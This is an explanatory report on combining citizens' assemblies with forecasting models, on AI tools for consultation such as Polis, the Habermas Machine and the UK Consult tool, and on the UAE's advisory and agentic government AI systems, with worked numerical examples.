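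A water authority could ask its assembly how many summers of hosepipe bans people would accept to avoid one serious shortage. Suppose the middle answer is 30. At £2 million per ban, as in the earlier example, that puts the cost of a shortage at £60 million, which officials can enter in place of £100 million. Members don't have to price harms such as fish deaths directly. In the earlier forecast, a ban cuts the risk by 8 percentage points, so it takes an average of 12.5 summers of bans to prevent one shortage. This is well below 30, so the system recommends the ban.

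Members can also set limits that no saving can outweigh, such as never cutting off the supply to people who have dialysis at home. Officials enter each of these limits as a constraint, which removes any option that breaks it, however cheap that option is.

The energy panel went further and used votes as model settings. Its 40 members met over two years to discuss heating, travel, shopping and food (Yuille, Broad and colleagues, 2026, *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies*). For heat pumps, the share of members willing to install one set the maximum share of existing homes that would get one in the model, and the speed of installation depended on when members said they would be willing. Members answered once for present conditions and again assuming the government dealt with their concerns, for example through grants and cheaper electricity. These answers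 became two scenarios, with more change in the second.

Meeting members' conditions made them willing to install heat pumps much sooner, but only modestly increased the number willing to install them. It made little difference to members' willingness to use car clubs, partly because they doubted that anyone would meet the conditions. A modeller could not have guessed these responses from the technology's cost.

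But the method also treats members' willingness as a forecast of what the whole country will do. In a panel of 40, each person counts for 2.5 percentage points of the nation's homes, and people don't always do what they say they will. Sales records and large surveys are probably better evidence of how many people will buy heat pumps. The panel is more useful for finding out which policies people would consider fair.

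### Questioning forecasts and choosing between options

Once forecasts exist, members can see what their preferences would lead to. The energy researchers combined the panel's two levels of change with three sets of assumptions about topics it had not discussed, giving six scenarios for the whole energy system. Members explored these on laptops in groups of three, using a dashboard that showed how lower energy use would reduce the need for power stations and for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

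Assembly members preferred a scenario with more change but wanted it to rely less on carbon-removal technology unproven at scale. The modellers shifted removals towards forests and soil, which provide 57% of the total in 2050 in the final version. Energy demand falls by 37% between 2025 and 2050. In the final vote, 84% of members supported at least that reduction, including 26% who wanted a larger one, and 16% thought it went too far.

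With so few members, the 84% is imprecise. Even if they had been a perfectly random sample, the share of the public who would reach the same view after the same process could be anywhere from about 70% to 92%. They were not a random sample, since they all lived within 90 minutes of central Manchester. Part of the 37% comes from the researchers' assumptions about topics that members never discussed. The study had no second panel that deliberated without the model, so it cannot show how much seeing the model's results changed members' minds.

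Members changed the model, though. They wanted Britain to grow more of its own food, so the energy savings from food were much lower than in the researchers' earlier scenarios. The savings from industry were higher than in even the most ambitious of those scenarios.

Climate Assembly UK was less closely connected to modelling. After the assembly, the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on carbon targets, adapted its analysis of flying to new scenarios for passenger demand, which were consistent with those the assembly had considered, according to *Sector summary aviation* (2020). This suggests that the assembly influenced which scenarios the committee modelled, but not that the committee adopted the one members preferred.

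Ipsos' *Citizens Panel for an accessible and affordable household vision of Net Zero* (2025) describes a panel the committee later commissioned on whether policies for heating, travel and diet were affordable and fair. Yuille and colleagues point out that this panel complemented the committee's modelling but was not part of it. They believe their own work was the first attempt to combine a representative panel with energy modelling in repeated rounds.

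A water authority's assembly could test assumptions in a similar way. A member might ask why the model assumes that everyone obeys a hosepipe ban. Officials could then rerun the model with lower compliance and report where the recommendation changes. If the ban's effect shrinks in proportion to compliance and a shortage costs £60 million, the ban remains the cheapest option until compliance falls to about 42%. The authority therefore needs only a rough estimate of compliance.

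### Reviewing results and revising thresholds

After a policy has been in force for a few years, members could compare the forecasts with what happened, and hear how much water the bans saved and whom they inconvenienced. Their job would be to say whether they still accept the trade-off. Suppose a hosepipe ban always removes two-thirds of the risk of a shortage, and an automatic trigger imposes one when the risk is high enough. The cost-loss rule then turns the members' answer into a threshold:

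threshold = 1 ÷ (share of the risk a ban removes × number of bans worth accepting to avoid one shortage)

If they would accept 30 bans, the threshold is 5%. If two long summers without hosepipes persuade them to accept at most 15, the threshold rises to 10% and bans become rarer.

If the forecasts are wrong, the forecasters should correct the model without needing a vote from assembly members. Without a record that separates forecasts from values, an assembly might raise the threshold to compensate for a fault in the model. If the supplier then fixed the fault, the authority would be left with too few bans.

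Having a citizens' assembly review the results of government action is still mostly a proposal. In February 2021, members of France's climate convention met to judge the government's response to their recommendations (Morrow, 2021, *French citizens' climate team judges government in final session*). But parliament had not yet debated the climate bill, so they were judging plans rather than results. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose that experts agree on early warning signs of transformative progress in AI, partly to support democratic governance. A government could also use such signs to decide when to reconvene an assembly.

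### The Odyssean Process

The Odyssean Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, proposed a fuller combination of expert foresight, deliberation and modelling in 2023. The Odyssean Institute's *The Odyssean Process* sets out the idea, and the institute's answers to readers fill in the order of the steps:

1. Experts look for emerging threats, trends and uncertainties, using structured methods to limit bias.
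2. Assembly members discuss their values and concerns before they see the experts' findings, so that the experts do not set the agenda.
3. Modellers test possible policies in many different futures, judging them by criteria that the members helped to choose.
4. Members study the experts' and modellers' findings, revise their views and, if necessary, ask for another round. The assembly makes the final recommendations.

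The modelling uses methods for planning under *deep uncertainty*. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) defines this as a situation in which people cannot determine which model is right, how likely different conditions are, or how to value the outcomes. Planners can't use the expected-cost formula without all three, so they look for a policy that does well enough in a wide range of futures and that they can adapt later.

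They often begin with a table called XLRM, after the four kinds of entry it contains. Balzer (2026) describes it as a way to connect the institute's expert workshops to an assembly. For a water authority it might look like this:

| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous factors (X) | Conditions the authority can't control | Rainfall, population growth |
| Levers (L) | Policies it could adopt | Leak repairs, hosepipe bans, a new reservoir |
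| Relationships (R) | How the factors and policies interact | A model of rivers, storage and demand |
| Metrics (M) | What counts as success | Summers with standpipes, water bills, fish stocks |

Members would mainly supply the metrics and suggest levers. Suppose they will tolerate standpipes in no more than one summer in 25 years. The modellers run each plan through 1,000 futures and find that a new reservoir meets the limit in 700 of them, while leak repairs combined with bans meet it in 850. Nobody knows how likely each future is, so this doesn't mean the second plan has an 85% chance of success. The modellers then examine the 150 futures in which it fails. If the population grows quickly in most of them, the authority can start with repairs and bans and agree to build the reservoir if growth passes a certain rate.

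The institute acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet combined all three components, and it has since begun a first run, on AI. According to the Odyssean Institute, experts took part in foresight exercises in February 2026, and a national citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom was due to finish in November. When it announced this, the institute was still recruiting people to model how the risks affect one another, so the link between the assembly and the modelling is the least tested part. The institute has also used its workshops to study AI regulation in India and the aftermath of a nuclear strike, but Balzer doesn't mention any participants chosen by lot in either.

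The energy panel is therefore better evidence that an assembly and a model can work together, although it lacked the Odyssean Process's separate round of expert foresight. Much of the rest exists only as a design. The University of Lancaster's *The role of deliberative public engagement in climate policy development* (2022) found it was still unclear how citizens' deliberation would link to established climate policymaking.

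### What authorities promise an assembly

An assembly usually has no legal power of its own, so its influence depends on its mandate. A weak mandate may promise only an answer. In a model mandate for a hypothetical British assembly on AI, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) has 100 members deliberate for 60 hours, after which the government must respond publicly to their main recommendations. Real mandates have varied a great deal:

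| Assembly | What the authority promised | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK | Committees of MPs would use the results when scrutinising the government | The government and Parliament |
| French climate convention | The president would pass on proposals "without filter" | The president, for three proposals, then parliament or the voters |
| Gdańsk, Poland | The mayor would carry out any recommendation with at least 80% support | The mayor, for anything with less support |
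| East Belgium | Parliament would debate the recommendations and explain any rejection | Parliament |

France made the most ambitious national promise. President Macron announced the convention in April 2019 and asked it how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to put its proposals to a referendum or a parliamentary vote, or to enact them directly as regulations, according to Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention*. The 150 members met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 for follow-up and rejected the other three, using what Carbone 4's *Climate law analysis* calls his "wild cards".

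Ministers, lobbyists and members then negotiated over the proposals, and many were dropped or weakened, according to *What went wrong with the French climate convention*. The government's climate bill left out a ban on advertising polluting products and a tax on heavy vehicles. Only 46 of the measures reached the bill, European Alternatives reports. The parliamentary committee's chair then rejected more than a quarter of the amendments as unrelated to the bill, including some that would have restored the convention's proposals. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

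How much of the convention's work survived depends on when and how people counted. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, give the most favourable figure for proposals adopted in full:

| Count | Unchanged | Partly adopted or modified | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention*, covering the bill and government orders | 10% | 37% | 53% |
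| Carbone 4, after two and a half years | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

By the latest count, about seven in ten proposals had some effect, which is more than the early disappointment suggested. But these figures count each proposal equally, and a modified proposal may be much weaker than the original. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. The convention also put ideas on the agenda from outside the established political debate.

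*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) describes the case as a warning about a state making a promise it cannot keep. Macron could not guarantee that parliament would pass the proposals, but he had not promised that. He could have sent parliament the members' own text and let it vote the proposals down. Instead, ministers decided what parliament would see, which "without filter" had seemed to rule out.

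Gdańsk's mayor promised to treat a citizens' assembly's recommendations as binding only if at least 80% of members supported them. The city's first assembly, in 2016, had about 60 members and considered how to prepare for heavy rain. The 80% rule makes some sense statistically. If 31 of 60 members support a measure, the true level of support among residents who had gone through the same process might be between 39% and 64%. If 48 support it, the range is 68% to 88%, so the mayor can be fairly sure of a majority. The drawback is that 13 opponents can stop a recommendation from becoming binding.

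The wording of the vote also matters more under such a rule. In the energy panel, 64% supported phasing out new gas boilers by 2035 under the right conditions, and another 25% could live with it. Those votes would bind a mayor only if "could live with it" counted as support.

According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, created the first permanent citizens' council with a standing power to set the agenda. The council chooses topics for separate assemblies, also drawn by lot, and follows up their recommendations with parliament. Parliament can reject any recommendation, but it can't avoid a subject by declining to call an assembly. A permanent council would also be well suited to reviewing an automatic trigger, because it would still exist when the results came in.

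An authority using an AI forecasting system could make a binding promise to enter the assembly's value for a shortage into the model unchanged. This promise would be smaller than Macron's and much easier to keep, because it concerns one number and anyone with access to the model's settings could check it. The authority could still reject the model's recommendation, provided it gave its reasons.

### Cost, speed, experts and elections

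The energy panel held 28 two-hour workshops online and eight full days in person. If a full day lasts six hours, each of the 40 members gave 104 hours, or about 4,200 hours in total, not counting the work of facilitators and modellers. No authority could run a panel like this for every decision.

It doesn't need to, because the authority can first run its model with a wide range of values to see whether the recommendation changes. The hosepipe ban is the best option for any value between £25 million and £433 million. If nobody seriously proposes a figure outside that range, an assembly on the question would waste money. If public opinion falls on both sides of £25 million, an assembly may be worth the expense, especially since its answer can be used for several summers.

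An assembly that takes three to six months also can't respond to a forecast that changes every week. One reader of the Odyssean proposal objected that governments often fail in a crisis because they lack time rather than a good process for consultation. The institute replied that a government has to do this work beforehand to act fast later. The flood scheme in Bangladesh supports this reply, since officials agreed on the plan before the forecast arrived, but preparation helps less in a crisis that nobody foresaw.

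The worry that experts steer an assembly is harder to dismiss. Organisers choose the question, the speakers and the scenarios, and CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021) concludes that an assembly's design has an important influence on what it recommends. Climate Assembly UK says that one of its four expert leads was the chief executive of the Climate Change Committee. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), written by observers of the French convention, reports that technical and legal experts contributed a great deal and that the emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. The energy panel's final scenario was close to the Climate Change Committee's. That might mean the committee had judged public opinion well, or that panel members had absorbed the view of the experts who briefed them.

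Modelling increases this risk. Another reader of the Odyssean proposal pointed out that people can check each other's arguments in an ordinary assembly but can't check sophisticated statistics, so whoever controls the model could control the result. The institute's answer is to teach members what models can and can't do, and to show them ranges instead of single figures. The reader suggested having several teams present competing models, or letting the assembly help supervise the modelling, which seems a stronger answer.

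Members of the energy panel judged the evidence for themselves. They asked whether models were biased towards academics' view of the world. When a presenter gave the global average for emissions from beef, some objected that the figure should have been for the United Kingdom. They also opposed a tax on meat, while supporting higher taxes on large cars and frequent flights. But many seemed more willing to believe a dairy farmer than official statistics, and EDRC reports that some wanted to hear more from influencers. Such scepticism protects members from misleading experts but may also lead them to reject accurate advice.

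Assemblies also lack electoral authority. Random selection makes them representative, but voters can't hold their members accountable as they could by removing a minister who gave the wrong weight to a shortage. This matters little when an assembly only advises, because an elected official still decides. Ireland instead put an assembly's recommendation to repeal the constitutional ban on abortion to a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. A promise to implement recommendations, as in Gdańsk, is harder to defend. The mayor who makes it is elected and can answer for it, but many residents may not have known about the promise when they voted.

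### Value questions and urgent technical ones

These strengths and weaknesses suggest giving assemblies some tasks and not others. Deciding how much risk to accept, and who should bear the burden of reducing it, takes reflection and varied experience more than technical training. These decisions are also unlikely to go out of date within weeks, so a slow process does little harm.

A citizens' assembly is poorly suited to finding out why a forecast doubled overnight. An engineer might discover a broken gauge in an hour. An assembly could not meet in time, most of its members would lack the skills, and the authority might not be able to show them details that would help someone attack the water supply.

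A reader objected to the Odyssean Institute that assemblies have succeeded on moral questions such as abortion, but catastrophic risks are more technical. The reader also argued that the public's influence over British planning has blocked building whose benefits are spread across the country. The institute replied that choosing which risks to prioritise, and whom to protect, is a moral question too. Planning is also a poor comparison, because the people who turn up to oppose a housing estate mostly live near it, while an assembly chosen by lottery would include many who live elsewhere.

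The boundary between values and facts is blurry. Measuring a model's success only in money is already a value judgement, and the complaint about beef shows that a member can spot a technical weakness. An assembly should therefore be free to question anything in the model. It makes less sense for members to vote on the chance of a shortage, since the authority can test that estimate against evidence.

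Emergencies need judgement from both an assembly and officials. An assembly can set limits in advance, such as allowing officials to lower water pressure for up to 48 hours but never to cut off a hospital. Officials then choose the response when a main bursts or a reservoir fails, and an assembly can later check whether they stayed within the limits. The same limits can apply to an automatic system, but they must be in its settings before the emergency begins.

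## AI in public consultation, and how much authority citizens would give it

Anyone can reply to a public consultation, whereas a citizens' assembly gives about a hundred people time to study a question. But people who reply to a consultation seldom see each other's answers, and officials can struggle to read them all. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. AI systems now help by grouping people with similar opinions, drafting statements that a group can support, and sorting written replies by theme.

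### Grouping opinions with Polis

On Polis, an open-source platform, participants post short statements and vote on other people's. Software groups people who vote alike, then shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. According to *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), Taiwan's participation programme, vTaiwan, uses Polis to inform government action.

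Suppose 1,000 people vote on a water authority's plans, and the software finds one group of 700 and another of 300:

| Statement | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban hosepipes early every summer | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Repair leaks before imposing any ban | 66% | 66% | 66% |

The early ban comes out ahead in a simple count, but hardly anyone in the smaller group wants it, while clear majorities in both groups support leak repairs.

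Polis works from votes, so it makes little use of people's reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, argue that such tools may miss the deeper exchange that agreement depends on. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, says most participation platforms offer better surveys rather than deliberation. Better surveys are still useful, for instance for finding the disagreements an assembly should spend its time on.

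### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, works with what people write. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who took roughly 15 minutes over each question:

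1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The people rank these drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
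6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
7. Each person chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

The voting rule in the simulated election matters because the model may write several nearly identical drafts. Suppose three people favour a hosepipe ban and two oppose it, and the model writes three similar drafts for the ban and one against. If each supporter prefers a different draft and only first choices count, the opposing draft wins with two votes, while the others get one each. The machine can use the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs, so any draft for the ban beats the draft against it by three to two.

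### What the 2024 experiments found

These results are now history. The team built the machine on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and today's models are far more capable. In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, of which these were the main ones:

| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement or a human mediator's | 439 | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
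| Revised statement or first draft | 1,692 | 64% to 68% preferred the revision |
| Agreement within groups after using the machine | 1,692, the same people | Rose by about 8 points |
| Agreement after only reading and rating each other's opinions | 372 | No significant change |

The human mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the study did not compare the machine with professional mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

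The agreement score is the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. If nobody is neutral, a rise of 8 points means about one person in 25 has changed sides. Some of the rise may come from the procedure itself rather than the AI, because in an exploratory analysis, views also converged when a human mediator's statement had won.

The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Agreement increased, as it had in the earlier groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of a full assembly, the participants met for only three one-hour sessions and heard no experts, so the event tested how an assembly might draft common ground but not how it would learn about a subject.

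### Criticisms and later tests

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises philosophical objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

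The machine's developers reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it as a fair record without sharing every view in it. They also say that designers can adjust the voting rule, for example to give minorities more weight. That answers the complaint that the values are hidden, but someone still has to make the political choice of which rule to use.

It is still unclear whether the machine can work for large groups. Tessler and colleagues concede that with thousands of people it might produce bland statements with little content. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. However, a minority view might still be lost. If 20% of people hold a view and are spread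 evenly, two to a table, they are outnumbered at every table, and their view may never reach the second round.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI as a facilitator in live discussions, where groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two styles of AI facilitation. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with it.

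### Sorting consultation replies with Consult

The British government's Consult tool is already at work on real consultations. It looks for common themes in the replies to each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. Three trials in 2025 compared its choices with those of human reviewers:

- Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as fillers, which drew about 2,000 responses.
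- Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), from the government team that built the tool, covered a consultation on disability benefits. Its 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses.
- The third trial covered the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry, with more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the results.

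The trials measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single reply,

F1 = 2 × number of themes in common ÷ (number Consult chose + number the reviewer chose)

If Consult picks themes A and B and the reviewer picks A, B and C, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

| Trial | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers, or two groups of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
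| Water | 0.79 and 0.82, against two groups | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On these figures, Consult agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other in two of the three trials. In the benefits trial, though, the reviewers saw Consult's choices before making their own, which favours the tool. Suppose two reviewers each change 27% of its choices, independently and never in the same way. Each will match Consult 73% of the time, but they will match each other only on the roughly 53% of choices that neither changed. Reviewers would agree more with any shared starting point than with each other, unless they often made the same corrections.

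A blind test avoids this problem. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (2025) describes testing a similar tool by having reviewers check its analysis and by comparing that analysis with work people had done without the tool. The department concluded that the tool was accurate.

In the water trial, the government reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult had an advantage because it could match either group, so the F1 scores are a fairer comparison.

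Officials usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. Makinson and colleagues found that Consult's errors had little effect on the rankings. In their example question, however, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 replies against 277 for theme B, while the reviewers ranked B first, with 329 replies against 250 for A.

Consult saved a lot of time and money on the water consultation. It sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. In the Scottish trial, reviewers typically took 23 seconds to check a response. At that speed, experts could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of the total. The water team also read stakeholders' responses in detail, so a water company's reply probably had a better chance of being read in full than a customer's.

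In May 2025 the UK government promised that officials would always review the themes and how its AI tool, Consult, had sorted consultation responses into them. They can do this on a dashboard without reading every response. By July 2026, demand for Consult exceeded capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) announced a waiting list before a planned 2027 rollout across government.

American authorities are using AI for similar work. Weinberg reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use policy. California has used it in Engaged California, a state programme that first asked residents how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

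### Losing minority views

Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might put these in a vague category such as "community impact" or omit them.

The usual accuracy tests could easily miss this. If a tool with an average F1 score of 0.82 got all 200 comments completely wrong, its average would fall by no more than 0.02. The benefits trial's comparison of rankings would not reveal the mistake either, because it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies.

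*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 benchmark, tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions. The models systematically under-represented minority positions. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another model scored the summaries and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.48. Newer models may do better.

In Scotland, Consult also often missed points that weren't on its list of themes. It labelled such points "Other" only 47 times, while reviewers used the label 793 times. The reviewers later said that most of the missing points had been on a longer list of themes, which Consult had shortened. In the benefits trial, officials chose themes from the long list, and reviewers found no suitable theme for only 4.5% of responses. Consult was also equally accurate for people with and without a disability.

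The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions more weight after participants criticised its first drafts. On average, 29% of a group were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% after the criticisms. People who reply to a consultation normally cannot correct the summary. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system categorised their input and letting them report mistakes. He would also bar any tool that preserves rare and dissenting views less well than human summarisers do.

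### Mass-produced replies

Anyone can answer a consultation, so organised groups can send large numbers of replies, often from real people with a shared concern. The Independent Water Commission, for example, considered responses to surveys by the campaign groups Organise and 38 Degrees, which worked with Surfers Against Sewage on its survey.

Fake replies to public consultations predate language models. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal US net-neutrality rules were fake. Officials can spot copies of a form letter by their matching text, but a language model can word each copy differently. This would probably cost very little, given that Consult reads and sorts a reply for about half a penny.

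A tool that counts themes would count all of these replies. If 700 genuine replies are about leaks and 600 are about bills, 101 invented replies about bills would make bills the top theme. Officials can check identities, but this may deter people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Officials can also report campaign replies separately and compare the totals with a random survey.

The better protection is not to treat a consultation as a vote. A reply that exposes a flaw in a drought plan is useful even if a machine wrote it, and 10,000 replies repeating a false claim don't make it true. To find out how many people hold a view, officials need to choose the sample themselves, as in a survey or a citizens' assembly, so that campaigners can't add themselves to it.

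### Weaker skills and simulated citizens

People may also become worse at deliberating when AI does it for them. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, makes this case in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists seven abilities that people develop by deliberating: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It argues that these abilities, like muscles, weaken without use.

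For each ability, the paper separates uses of AI that replace it from uses that strengthen it. For example, a chatbot that writes a member's contribution replaces dialogue, while live translation lets members talk to people they could not otherwise understand. The paper considers it harmful for a system to merge people's opinions into a consensus without them meeting. The Habermas Machine did this when it was tested, since its participants never spoke to each other.

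The argument is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Chwalisz and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how different designs affect these abilities. AI might also improve them. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that uses AI characters, based on real people's voices, to teach users how to find consensus.

Other designers want AI to deliberate in people's place. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative, because tools such as the Habermas Machine speed up the mediator's work but still need participants to read, write and come back.

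People change their minds when they deliberate, which is a problem for an AI representative built from their earlier opinions. One built before the virtual assembly would have started with 60% support for reducing the prison population. Someone would have had to ask the members to know whether that support should rise to 75% by the end.

The Habermas Machine also simulates each participant, in the model that predicts their rankings, but it uses the predictions only to choose which drafts to show, and the real people then vote. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) similarly argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should help people reflect, summarise their contributions and keep discussion civil, but stay separate from formal decisions.

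### Who people want to decide

Surveys suggest that most people would set roughly the same limit on AI's authority. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment with 572 people that compared decisions by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, and by politicians and AI together. Participants judged whether citizens had a say, whether the process was sound and whether the results would be good.

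Respondents thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and results about the same whether politicians worked with AI or alone, and they tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. The finding of no difference is fairly rough, because if a third of the sample judged each arrangement, the study could easily have missed a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation.

Three studies in the United Kingdom similarly found that people wanted AI to have much less weight in public decisions than politicians, experts or citizens (Haesevoets et al., 2024, *How Do Citizens Perceive the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Decisions?*). People were more willing to let AI advise those groups than to let it decide.

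*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it. The effect was strongest among people already sceptical of AI. An assembly that advertises its use of AI might therefore attract an unrepresentative group, and organisers may need to balance members' attitudes to AI as they do age and income.

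The German participants had only a description to judge, whereas people in the DeepMind experiment used the Habermas Machine and judged its output. They knew that an algorithm had written statements for them and still preferred its drafts to a person's slightly more than half the time. Experience with AI may make people more favourable to it, but the two studies asked different questions, and people who dislike AI may have avoided the DeepMind experiment.

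Survey descriptions also leave out facts that could change people's answers. "Politicians advised by AI" could mean a minister who weighs each recommendation or one who approves them all. In practice, officials can review recommendations as little as they did in Poland's job centres, and people who accept AI advice in a survey have not necessarily accepted so little review.

Public acceptance does not make an arrangement legitimate. Many Australians might have told a pollster in 2015 that they were happy for software to check benefit claims against tax records, but Robodebt's debts would still have been unlawful. An unpopular hosepipe ban can be legitimate if the water company has the power to impose it, gives its reasons and listens to objections. Public opinion still matters to the company, because a ban saves little water if people ignore it. Before giving a model more authority, the company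 could tell customers how often the model has been right and how often directors have overruled it, then ask what they think.

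## Whether an advisory system stays advisory

A government that adopts AI only as an adviser may not keep it in that role, because a small change to the software can be enough to let it carry out its own recommendations. The United Arab Emirates is building advisory and automatic systems at the same time.

### The Emirati systems

In April 2025, the UAE's Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect the country's laws, court rulings and public services through AI. The new system would track how laws affect people and the economy, and regularly suggest changes. The government expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

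In January 2026 in Davos, the Cabinet's secretariat presented a white paper on the system, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. It describes a live digital copy of the legal system that could propose amendments and simulate their effects. AI would assist legislators, and people would remain the decision-makers at every critical point, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) quotes the Cabinet's secretary-general as saying that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". The white paper prioritizes coherent, clear law over speed, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*.

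Three months later, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a much larger plan to move half of government sectors and services within two years to *agentic AI*, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May the Cabinet approved the first list of services to convert and put each minister in charge of a team, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The work was still at an early stage in August, when officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track, as Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports.

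In September the UAE Cabinet launched 32 specialised AI advisors for its own work, which assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal and make recommendations. It also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with support from agentic AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

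On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole agentic project and a shared platform, FedAI, where ministries will build and run their agents. It also reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant people will use to request government services, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

| System | What AI does | Who authorises the result | Latest announced stage |
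|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory intelligence | Finds gaps in the law and proposes changes | People, at every critical point | In development in January 2026 |
| Cabinet AI advisors | Assess proposals and make recommendations | Ministers, by implication | Launch approved in September 2026 |
| System for issuing Cabinet decisions | Supports the issuing of decisions | No details announced | Approved in September 2026 |
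| Agentic services and operations | Carry out tasks and make some decisions | No details announced for each service | First list approved in May 2026; half due by spring 2028 |
| Mira | Takes requests in conversation and helps complete them | No details announced | Due in March 2027 |

The system for issuing Cabinet decisions raises the hardest question, because issuing a decision is close to authorising it. AI might only format and circulate text that ministers have already approved, or a decision might take effect unless a minister objects, which would be automatic implementation. The government has promised a "governed framework" for the system but did not describe it in the announcement.

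These announcements are about plans, approvals and targets. None includes figures on how often ministers consult the AI advisors or reject their recommendations, although the government does publish usage figures for other systems. The September announcement, for example, included a figure of more than 308 million digital transactions with federal bodies in 2025.

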